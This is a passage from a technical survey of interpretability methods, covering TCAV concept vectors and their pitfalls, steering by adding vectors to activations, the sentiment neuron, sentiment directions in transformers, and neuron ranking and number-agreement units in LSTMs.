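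A concept vector also depends on which images are used as examples without the concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed vectors for features that dermatologists look for. With random images as the negative examples, the classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the feature raised their accuracy to 60–75%, but vectors with opposite meanings then often resembled each other more than they resembled any other vector. For example, the vector for "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity only with "irregular vascular structures".

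Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this happened because both concepts shared a negative set. If each vector points from the average negative image to the average concept image, two concepts with the same negatives have the same starting point, and that alone can make their vectors similar. They concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores. The scores had looked plausible, because they agreed across layers for many of the concepts and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect.

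### Red triangles and contradictory layers

Concepts that occur together can share a direction, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They studied it with synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes, controlling which properties occurred together. When every combination was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. The two vectors were somewhat similar when only triangles could be red, and almost identical when red and triangle always occurred together.

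In the dataset where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on shape and texture. Nicolson and colleagues call the score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle and so probably did not use colour. But every red shape in this dataset is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without ever making a mistake. Testing the network on pictures of red squares, which it never saw in training, would distinguish the two explanations, which the TCAV score alone cannot do.

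Scores can also depend on the layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but had no effect in earlier layers, although the classifiers detected stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. Nicolson and colleagues compared layers for 6 classes and 16 concepts. In 14% of cases, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest about whether the concept raised or lowered the class score. They recommend testing several layers, which can reveal such disagreements but can't determine which layer is right.

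### Tampering with the examples

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that an attacker can falsify a TCAV result without touching the network. They took the images that define a concept, such as stripes, and changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They chose the changes so that the images' activations in one layer moved towards the average for 1,000 unrelated images. The altered images still look striped to a person, but the vector computed from them no longer represents stripes, and the zebra class appears much less sensitive to the concept. (They measured the average derivative instead of the share of positive ones.)

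An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer. Brown and Kvinge altered photographs of corgis so that their activations moved towards the average for honeycomb textures, and the concept "corgi" then looked important for the class "honeycomb". Images they altered using GoogLeNet also hid the importance of stripes in two networks with different designs, so an attacker doesn't need access to the network under test.

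The attack requires access to the concept images, which is most plausible for public collections that many researchers reuse. A user who gathers fresh images avoids it. Ordinary random noise added to the concept images also changed the results, which is more concerning for everyday use.

### Scores that do not settle

Even when nobody has tampered with the images, the random set differs from one run to the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under fairly mild assumptions that the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Their experiments on photographs, tables, text and combined image-text models matched this result. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant even as the vector became more stable.

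They trace this to images whose true sensitivity is close to zero, where a slight change in the vector flips the sign. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, describe the problem with a simple model. For one image, they treat the computed sensitivity as a normally distributed number with mean μ, the true sensitivity, and variance σ²/N. The chance that it comes out positive is then Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, the chances are:

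| Sample size N | True sensitivity 0.1 | True sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 50% |
| 100 | 84% | 50% |
| 400 | 98% | 50% |

More data settles the sign of a concept's effect on an image, even if the effect is small. If the concept has no effect, the measured sign is equally likely to be positive or negative at any sample size. All the images of a class share the same concept vector, so their signs can flip together instead of averaging out.

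Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images over many runs and averaging the scores, much as Kim and colleagues did, but Schnoor and colleagues object that this makes the vector in each run noisier. In the example, for the image with sensitivity 0.1, 16 runs of 25 random images each give an average score of about 0.69 (standard deviation 0.12), while a single run of 400 gives 0.98 on average (standard deviation 0.15). Splitting makes the score more stable, but partly by pulling it towards 0.5, so a reader can't tell whether a score near 0.5 comes from a weak concept or a small sample.

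Schnoor and colleagues propose using all the data to compute one vector and replacing each yes-or-no vote with Φ(√N S/σ), where N is the sample size and S is the computed sensitivity. In their model, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With N = 400 and σ = 1, an S of 0.1 gives a vote of 0.98 and an S of 0.02 gives 0.66. The new vote accounts for uncertainty in S, but it doesn't remove the instability they criticize. Their analysis implies that for a concept with no effect, the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size.

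### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV can test only the concepts that a user thinks of and has images for. To address this, *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which finds candidate concepts automatically. ACE takes 50 photographs of a class and divides each one three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the segments range from textures to whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the network and groups segments with similar activations into 25 clusters. It keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, discards clusters that come from only a few photographs, and computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster.

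Thirty people tried to spot the odd one out among six images, five of which came from the same concept. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with concepts that people had labelled, so the clusters are coherent. Naming the clusters was harder. When participants described a cluster in one word, on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

ACE also identified players' jerseys, which a user might not have thought to test, as the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball. Of 50 training photographs that the researchers checked, 48 contained a jersey. For a sample of 100 classes, removing the five most important concepts from the photographs made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had got right. In another test, the researchers pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20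 of the classes, the network still gave the right answer more than 80% of the time.

ACE replaces the user's images with isolated, enlarged segments on a grey background, which the network never saw during training. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) warns that such segments could bias the explanations, and *Sparks of Explainability* repeats the objection in a comparison with CRAFT, a later method. The pasted images have the same weakness. ACE can also split one concept into several, as it did with wavy, calm and shiny sea, and it can't find a concept that isn't a patch of pixels, such as symmetry. The user no longer has to choose the concepts, but the segmentation and the number of clusters determine which ones can appear.

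### Adding the vector to the activations

Later research on language models uses similar vectors for steering, which means changing what a model writes by altering its activations while it runs. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Subramani and colleagues in 2022 on guiding text generation, and by Zou and colleagues in 2023 on traits such as honesty and sentiment. A steering vector often comes from two contrasting sets of examples, say cheerful and gloomy sentences, just as a concept vector does. The difference lies in the next step:

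| | TCAV | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Vector v | From examples with and without a concept | Often from examples with and without a trait |
| Operation | Computes ∇h(a) · v | Replaces a with a + αv and continues the run |
| Activations a | Unchanged | Changed by an amount that α sets |
| Result | The share of inputs with a positive derivative | A different output |

For a very small α, the two operations carry the same information, since

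h(a + αv) ≈ h(a) + α ∇h(a) · v

With the gradient and vector from the zebra example, α = 0.1 should raise the score by about 0.04. Steering usually needs a change large enough to see in the output, and the approximation can fail at that size, so a TCAV score doesn't predict what strong steering will do. For example, suppose a layer has one unit with activation a, and the later score is ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 3). At a = 1 the score is 1 and its derivative is 1, so TCAV counts the input as positive. Adding 1 to a raises the score to 2, but adding 6 lowers it to −1.

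The same two sets of examples can also yield different vectors, depending on the method. TCAV originally used the normal to a classifier's decision boundary, while a common alternative subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two units, and some unrelated property raises or lowers both units together. The difference of averages is (1, 0). Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the unrelated property, which helps the classifier, so its normal points along (1, −1). If the gradient is (1, 2), the difference of averages gives a sensitivity of 1, while the normal gives a negative sensitivity. The normal detects the concept better here, but only the difference of averages is the change that the concept makes to the activations, which is presumably what someone who adds a vector wants.

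The gap may be small in practice. *FastCAV* (2025) subtracts the average of all the images from the average of the concept images, which always gives the same direction as subtracting the average of the random images. It reports TCAV explanations for GoogLeNet similar to those from the usual classifier. For steering, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), whose experiments included a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, recommend the difference of averages, with all the random examples in one large set. Their advice on TCAV scores is different because steering uses the vector itself rather than counting signs, so it benefits fully from a more stable vector.

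In the experiment behind their advice to test several layers, Nicolson and colleagues steered an image network, ResNet-50, by adding a small multiple of the stripes vector to the activations in one layer. They let the network compute the next layer and compared the result with adding that next layer's own stripes vector. The two never matched, even when they adjusted the second vector to fit as closely as possible, although vectors from random images matched even less closely. Vectors with the same label can thus have different effects in different layers, which matters as much for choosing where to steer as for interpreting a TCAV score.

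Earlier work had already added vectors to a network's activations. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted a language model's activations along a probe's direction in 2018, and *GAN Dissection* forced units on to make doors appear. Steering adds to TCAV a test that uses a change of realistic size and gives a result people can inspect. Like TCAV, it depends on the examples used to find the vector. In the dataset where only triangles are red, a step along the vector for "red" is also a step towards "triangle". In TCAV this would appear only as a higher score, but in a model that produces pictures or text, unwanted triangles might show up in the output.

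## The sentiment neuron

Researchers also came across single units in recurrent language networks that had a clear meaning without being trained to have one, whereas a concept vector starts from examples that a user has chosen. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code, then coloured the text according to the value of a cell-state unit. One unit tracked line length, starting each line at a high value and falling a little with every character. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose as the code became more deeply indented.

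In the LSTM's update rule, a gate f slightly below 1 is enough to produce the line counter. If a new line sets a unit to 1 and nothing adds to it afterwards, an f of 0.97 reduces the unit to 0.12 by the 70th character, and later computations can use a low value to predict that the line is about to end. One quotation unit stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit developed on shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

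The evidence for these units is a set of coloured passages, which show that the units respond to quotations but not that the network uses these units. The best LSTMs did predict better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters, especially for characters that depend on distant text, so they must carry long-range information somewhere.

### One unit among 4,096

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, did something similar on a much larger scale to test whether a network that only predicts text would learn features useful for other tasks. They used a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which each possible input has its own rule for updating the network's state, with one layer of 4,096 units. They trained it for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, or 38 billion bytes (a byte is one character of plain English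 text). By the end, its loss was 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to giving the correct next byte a probability of about 0.46 on a typical step.

To classify a review, they ran the network over the text, took the 4,096 cell values after the last byte, squashed them to between −1 and 1, and trained a linear classifier on them. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, the classifier reached 91.8% accuracy. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models. The classifier needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat every earlier result.

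The classifier's penalty on large weights gave a clue to why so few labels were enough. Radford and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the quantity that training minimizes. Suppose unit A is 1 on positive reviews and −1 on negative ones, unit B is 0.5 and −0.5, and the weighted sum must be 1 for a positive review. Using A alone requires a weight of 1 and using B alone requires a weight of 2, so the penalty favors A.

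| Weights on A and B | Weighted sum | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Sum of squared weights (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The L1 penalty favours putting all the weight on A, while the more common L2 penalty favours sharing it. Unit B also separates the reviews perfectly but gets a weight of zero under L1, so a near-zero weight doesn't mean that a unit lacks the information. L1 works well with few labels when most inputs are irrelevant, and it had worked better here. Radford and colleagues therefore looked at how much each unit contributed on several datasets, and found one that tracked sentiment.

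On full-length IMDB film reviews, the distribution of the unit's final values had two clearly separated peaks, one for each sentiment. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that the unit holds "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis".

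"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" does not establish why sentiment ended up on one unit. The network has a clear reason to learn sentiment, since knowing that a review is angry helps to predict its next words. The paper also suggests that the gates encourage properties to line up with units, because each gate multiplies a single unit. Suppose a network stored sentiment as the sum of two units and the type of product as their difference. To forget the product and keep the sentiment, it would have to replace both units with their average, which it cannot do by multiplying each unit separately. If each property has its own unit, the network can keep the sentiment with a gate of 1 and forget the product with a gate of 0. The network could still get the same result from the shared units by adding new values to them, so this is a reason to expect single-unit codes in an LSTM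 but not a guarantee of them.

### Writing reviews with the unit held fixed

Radford and colleagues also had the model generate text one byte at a time while they held the sentiment unit at +1 or −1, and they printed random samples. At +1, the samples included praise for a hammock and a pair of trousers. At −1, every sample contained a complaint, but some also contained praise, and one began by calling the product a great little item. The researchers suggest that the praise in these samples may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They did not report how often fixing the unit produced text with the intended sentiment.

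In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured how fixing the sentiment neuron's value affected the text generated by a network of the same design. They took 1,000 real reviews each from Amazon and Yelp and generated 20 new reviews from each real one. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, checked whether the new reviews had the same sentiment as the original. Fixing the neuron at the value for the original's sentiment raised the share of matching reviews from 63.2% to 70.7% on Amazon. On Yelp, the share went from 71.0% to 70.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

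This comparison probably understates the unit's effect, because even without the intervention, the network had just processed the original review, which would normally push the unit towards the right value. But about three in ten reviews had the wrong sentiment even with the unit held at the right value, so the unit influences the sentiment of the text but doesn't determine it.

### Outside product reviews

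The network's advantage was limited to text like its training data. One test involved judging how closely two descriptions of pictures or videos were related in meaning. The network's scores had a correlation of 0.792 with human ratings, compared with 0.868 for the best earlier method. On a dataset of opinions from other sources, the network scored 88.5%, compared with 93.3% for a supervised method.

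Even on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled reviews and rose by little more than one point as the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. With all the labels it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier based only on counts of short word sequences. Radford and colleagues point out that Yelp reviewers discuss hospitality and location, which rarely come up in product reviews. They also suspect that a network working byte by byte is influenced mostly by the last few sentences of a long text.

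These scores come from all 4,096 units, so they show the limits of the whole representation. They also suggest that the sentiment neuron depends considerably on the training data. Sentiment is one of the most useful things to track in product reviews, and a network trained on novels or encyclopaedias would benefit less from a unit that tracks it.

### What the other units hold

A threshold on the sentiment neuron is nearly enough to classify long reviews, and changing the neuron's value affects the text the network writes. Neither result shows that the network stores sentiment only there. The other units add just 0.58 points on IMDB when the sentiment neuron is available, but finding out what they hold without it requires removing it.

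In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) used the weights that Radford and colleagues had released. They trained one classifier on all the units, one on all except the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone. Besides SST and IMDB, they used short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and a set of customer reviews.

| Inputs to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
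|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron never lowered the score by more than 0.7 points. Using only that neuron lowered the score by about three points on the three sets of shorter texts. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron on SST. This is strong evidence against the claim that one unit holds almost all the information.

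Many units that each predict sentiment weakly can predict it well together. Suppose each unit has an average value of 0.13 on positive reviews and −0.13 on negative ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The sign of a single unit is right about 55% of the time. If the noise is independent across units, adding up 100 of them multiplies the signal by 100 but the noise by only 10, and the sign of the total is right about 90% of the time. Units in a real network share some of their noise, so 100 of them would each have to be right more than 55% of the time to reach 90% together. Donnelly and Roegiest found a few units that each rivalled the sentiment neuron.

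However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs, not from the network. The sentiment neuron was still active when the network computed the other activations, and in an LSTM the state after each character feeds into the gates of every unit at the next. The other units may therefore contain copies of what the sentiment neuron recorded. Neither paper tested whether the network depends on the neuron, which would require zeroing it while the network runs and measuring how much worse the network predicts the next byte.

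They did confirm that the finding was not specific to one training run. Their own reproduction of the network and one by the chip company Nvidia each had a strongly predictive unit, though with the opposite sign to the original.

They also showed that the final state depends heavily on the end of the text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, and adding "Terrible" cut it to 72.16%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one extra word had little effect, but ten copies cut accuracy to 50–53%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text stayed at about 89% on SST with either word added. This suggests that the sentiment information was available earlier in the text, and that the full classifier's errors did not arise simply because adding "Terrible" to a one-line positive review changes its sentiment.

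### A direction in transformers

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment in transformers trained on general text. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and openly released Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They cite the sentiment neuron as earlier work that "implies a linear representation of sentiment". The implication holds because a unit is a special case of a direction.

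Tigges and colleagues wrote template reviews of the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", with positive or negative adjectives and verbs. They computed a direction for sentiment from the activations at the adjective in five ways, including taking the difference between the positive and negative averages and using the weights of a linear probe. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. None was concentrated on a few units, so there was no sentiment neuron. They had expected this, because they measured the running total to which each part of a transformer adds its output. No operation acts on that total entry by entry, the way an LSTM's gates act on its state, so properties such as sentiment are less likely to line up with single entries.

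To test whether a model uses the direction, they paired texts of opposite sentiment and swapped only the component along it:

h′ = h + (h₂ · v − h · v) v

Here h is the activation for one text, h₂ the activation for its opposite, and v the direction, scaled to length 1. They counted how often the swap reversed the answer of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, using the best layer for each direction.

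| Direction | Template reviews reversed | SST phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the output when swapped | 100% | 53.5% |
| Weights of a linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

All the sentiment directions did far better than a random one, but on real phrases, those that merely detect sentiment reversed only about one answer in six. The direction in the top row came from training on the same effect that the test measures, although on template reviews rather than SST. Tigges and colleagues warn that this training method can overfit. The claim that one direction "mostly captures" sentiment is therefore much better supported for the templates than for ordinary reviews.

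### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues also traced how sentiment gets from the emotional words to the model's answer. In a transformer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. In GPT-2 small, they identified nine heads that carry out most of this process on the template reviews. Some copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the word "movie" near the end. Others then copy it from all three words to the last word, where the model predicts what comes next. The word "movie" has no sentiment of its own, so the model must be using it to store a summary.

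Punctuation can serve the same purpose. In another template, one character loves parties, another hates them, and the model must predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Swapping the activations for the whole phrase about parties, including its comma, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Swapping the words alone reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas by 37%. When the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences after the phrase, the full stop at its end became more important. With 22 extra tokens (words or pieces of words), it mattered slightly more than the phrase itself.

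The test on real text used SST reviews that contained a comma and that the largest Pythia model classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every position and layer lowered it to 62%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, which is the 76% reported in the paper's abstract. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

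Replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered performance by 19 points, almost the same drop as from removing only the sentiment direction. This suggests that most of what the commas contribute to this task lies along that direction.

Parts of the study repeat the 2017 work with newer models. Both groups used a linear classifier to locate sentiment, and both changed the sentiment of generated text by altering activations. Radford and colleagues did this by overwriting a unit, and Tigges and colleagues by adding a multiple of a direction. The later study also compared its effects with those of random directions and removed sentiment from the running model. No one had run these two checks on the sentiment neuron, but researchers had already applied them to units in image classifiers in 2018. The later study's main addition, which has no counterpart in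 the 2017 paper, is its account of which attention heads move sentiment and where the model stores it along the way.

### Removal tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have found similar directions in newer models, but their estimates of how much the models rely on these directions differ. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, wrote about 50 short passages for each of nine categories, such as joy, fear and a neutral baseline, and averaged the activations for each category. The direction along which the nine averages differed most tracked positive and negative sentiment, although no passage was labelled positive or negative. Removing this direction at every layer lowered accuracy on SST by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, where accuracy fell to chance. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, though Radwan tried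 only three per model.

Adding the direction back to steer generated text worked in Llama and Mistral models but not in Gemma or Qwen models, even though removing it did the most damage in the Qwen family. A model may need a direction to classify text even when adding that direction does not steer the text it generates.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, question whether random directions are a fair control. They computed directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models and removed all eight at one layer. On tweets, this lowered scores by more than nine points in both models, while removing eight random directions lowered them by less than one. But the emotion directions also account for much more of each activation. In the larger model, removing them changed the activations by 8.10% of their squared length, compared with 0.35% for the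 random ones. Some of the damage may therefore come from the size of the change, and the same objection applies to the controls used by Radwan and by Tigges and colleagues.

When Khan and colleagues removed only part of the emotion component, to make the changes equally large, the extra loss on tweets shrank to 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. On SST, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models, and no SST result was statistically significant after they corrected for eight comparisons.

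This control has a weakness. The squared change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so matching the random directions means removing only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. A sentiment value of +2 that loses 40% is still +1.2, so a model that depends entirely on the sign of that value could still give the right answer. The matched test shows that emotion directions matter more than random ones for tweets, but the small losses don't show that the models depend on emotion directions only slightly. Full removal may exaggerate this dependence.

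Researchers have also returned to studying single units. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranked the units inside each layer of a language model by their importance for an emotion and set the top ones to zero. It then measured how far the running total, to which each layer adds its output, pointed along an emotion direction. Zeroing the top two to four units per layer produced most of the effect, and zeroing as many as 128 added little. These units come before the layer adds its output, and gates act on each one separately, as in an LSTM. The test shows that a few units in each layer supply much of the emotion direction, but not how the model's text would change without them.

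## Ranking and testing neurons in language networks

Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron because one weight in their classifier stood out. In 2018, a team at MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute began systematically ranking every neuron in a language network, with and without labelled text. In 2019, another group worked out how a few neurons in a language model make a verb agree with its subject.

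### Neurons that several networks share

To find a neuron for the past tense, researchers normally start with text in which the past-tense verbs are labeled. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Anthony Bau (not the David Bau of network dissection), Belinkov and colleagues looked for a way to rank neurons without such labels. They assumed that if separately trained networks all develop a similar neuron, it probably matters for translation. They trained 18 LSTM networks on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, three per language, and the other three copied English.

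Each network has an encoder, which produces a list of activations for every word of the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation from them. The simplest score for neuron i in the encoder of network m is

MaxCorr(i, m) = max |ρ(xᵢᵐ, xⱼⁿ)|, over every neuron j in every other network n

where x is a neuron's list of activations over a text and ρ is the correlation between two such lists. A score near 1 means that some other network has an almost identical neuron, possibly with the opposite sign. Bau and colleagues also tried a stricter score, which required a good match in every other network, and two that allowed the match to involve many neurons at once.

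To check the rankings, they ran the encoder, set chosen neurons to zero, and then ran the decoder to produce a translation. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on overlap with human translations. In an English–Spanish network, zeroing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by two or three.

Many of the top-ranked neurons tracked something simple. A word's position in its sentence explained 92% of the variance in one neuron, and the word's identity explained 94% in another. Another highly ranked neuron responded to numbers only at the start of a sentence, where they open an item in a list. Researchers would probably not think to label text for that property in advance, which is a good argument for ranking neurons without labels.

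The team then tried to change translations by overwriting neurons' activations. This time they used labels to choose the neurons that best predicted the tense, number or gender of the translated word, so the results don't test the label-free ranking. They calculated each neuron's average activation for the two values of a property, such as past and present, and set its activation to a level interpolated or extrapolated from those averages. A trial succeeded if the translated word had the intended tense, number or gender.

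| Change | Neurons overwritten | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Few of the failed attempts to change present-tense verbs left them in the present tense. In 42% of all cases, the translation had no tensed word at that point. The setting that worked best for tense lowered overall translation quality by about two BLEU points.

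Some of the changes needed extreme values. For "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", setting the tense neuron to 0 produced a present-tense verb in Spanish, but French needed −20. Chinese, which does not usually mark tense, needed −50 to switch to a form meaning "is supporting". The outputs of an LSTM lie between −1 and 1, so the decoder had never received values near −20 or −50 in training. These two examples show that the neuron can push the translation towards the present, but not that it normally does so.

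### Ranking by the weights of a classifier

Much the same team also developed a ranking that uses labels. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the network's activations. Training minimized

loss = − Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where zᵢ is the list of activations for word i, lᵢ is its correct label, θ stands for the classifier's weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of two penalties. The combination is called an elastic net. Its first penalty is the L1 penalty that picked out the sentiment neuron. The second, the L2 penalty, shares weight among neurons that carry the same information, so that all of them can appear in the ranking.

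Dalvi and colleagues built the ranking by first taking the neurons with the largest absolute weights for each label, up to a small percentage of that label's total weight. They then raised the percentage in steps, adding the newly included neurons to the list each time.

In a translation network, information about months of the year was concentrated in a couple of neurons, while nouns and verbs each involved dozens. Nine of the ten words that most activated one neuron were names of months, and the other was "presidential". Small, closed sets of words generally involved fewer neurons than open ones.

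The main check was to keep a tenth of the neurons, either from the top or from the bottom of the ranking, and set the classifier's other inputs to zero. The researchers also retrained the classifier on each tenth alone. For English parts of speech, its accuracy was:

| Network and classifier | All neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, original classifier | 93.5% | 69.8% | 15.8% |
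| Translation, retrained | 93.5% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| Language model, original classifier | 92.9% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Language model, retrained | 92.9% | 85.8% | 62.4% |

The gap between top and bottom is much smaller after retraining. In the translation network, the bottom tenth still reaches 80.6% accuracy, so the 15.8% mostly reflects the small weights that put those neurons at the bottom. The 93.5% is only 1.9 points above the 91.6% scored by a rule that gives each word its most common tag without using any network. The classifier did worse than this rule in two of twelve comparisons. A large weight may therefore mark a neuron that responds to certain common words rather than one that represents grammar.

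These checks test the classifier, but Dalvi and colleagues also removed neurons from the translation network. Removing the neurons at the top of the part-of-speech ranking damaged translation less than removing those at the top of the label-free ranking, but more than removing those at the bottom of the label-free ranking. The neurons that best predict grammatical labels are therefore not the ones translation depends on most. Removing neurons by the label-free ranking also did more damage than removing them by variance, so the label-free ranking does not simply pick the neurons that vary most.

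*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied the elastic-net method to newer, general-purpose models. It found that neurons specialized in word-level properties were more common in the lower layers, while neurons specialized in syntax were more common in the higher ones.

### How an LSTM keeps track of the subject

After "The boy near the cars", a good language model should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet", even though the nearest noun is plural. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) investigated how an LSTM does this. The network had two layers of 650 units and was trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The researchers counted a sentence as correct if the right form of the verb got the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

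They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. Only zeroing unit 988 or unit 776 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the harder sentences, where the subject and a later noun differ in number.

| Sentence | Full network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets… | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
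| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet… | 99.0% | little change | 78.3% |

Unit 988 matters when the subject is singular and unit 776 when it is plural. To see how they work, recall the LSTM's update rule, c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g. The unit then outputs o × tanh(c), where o is another gate. An idealized version of the singular unit behaves like this:

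| Word | f (keep old value) | i (admit new value) | g (candidate) | c (stored value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| near | 1 | 0 | anything | −1 |
| the | 1 | 0 | anything | −1 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

At "boy", the unit clears its old value and stores −1, which stands for a singular subject. At "cars", the closed input gate keeps out a different candidate value. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the unit sends tanh(−1), or about −0.76, to the output layer.

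The outgoing weights turn this number into a preference between verb forms. The singular unit has negative weights to singular verbs and positive weights to plural ones. If those weights were −2 and +2, the unit would add 1.52 to the score for "greets" and subtract 1.52 from the score for "greet". This difference of 3.04 would multiply the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 21. Likewise, the plural unit stores a negative value for plural subjects, which favours plural verbs.

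The recorded gates and cell values followed this pattern closely, except that the input gate stayed partly open for the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

The gates need a signal to open and close at the right words. A gate's value is σ(s), where s is a weighted sum of inputs, including other units' previous activations, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. To look for the source of the signal, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict from the network's activations how many phrases were still open at each word. Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights. Its activity stayed positive from the subject to the verb, even with other nouns and verbs in between, and dropped immediately afterwards.

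They then examined the weights from unit 1150 to the gates of the two number units. The weights to the forget gates were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for incoming connections, and those to the input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below it. So when unit 1150 is positive, it pushes f towards 1 and i towards 0, which is the holding state in the table. If it contributed +5 to the forget gate's sum and −5 to the input gate's, with no other contributions, f would be 0.993 and i would be 0.007. When unit 1150 turns negative after the verb, the same weights push the gates the other way, and the number units can store the number of a new subject.

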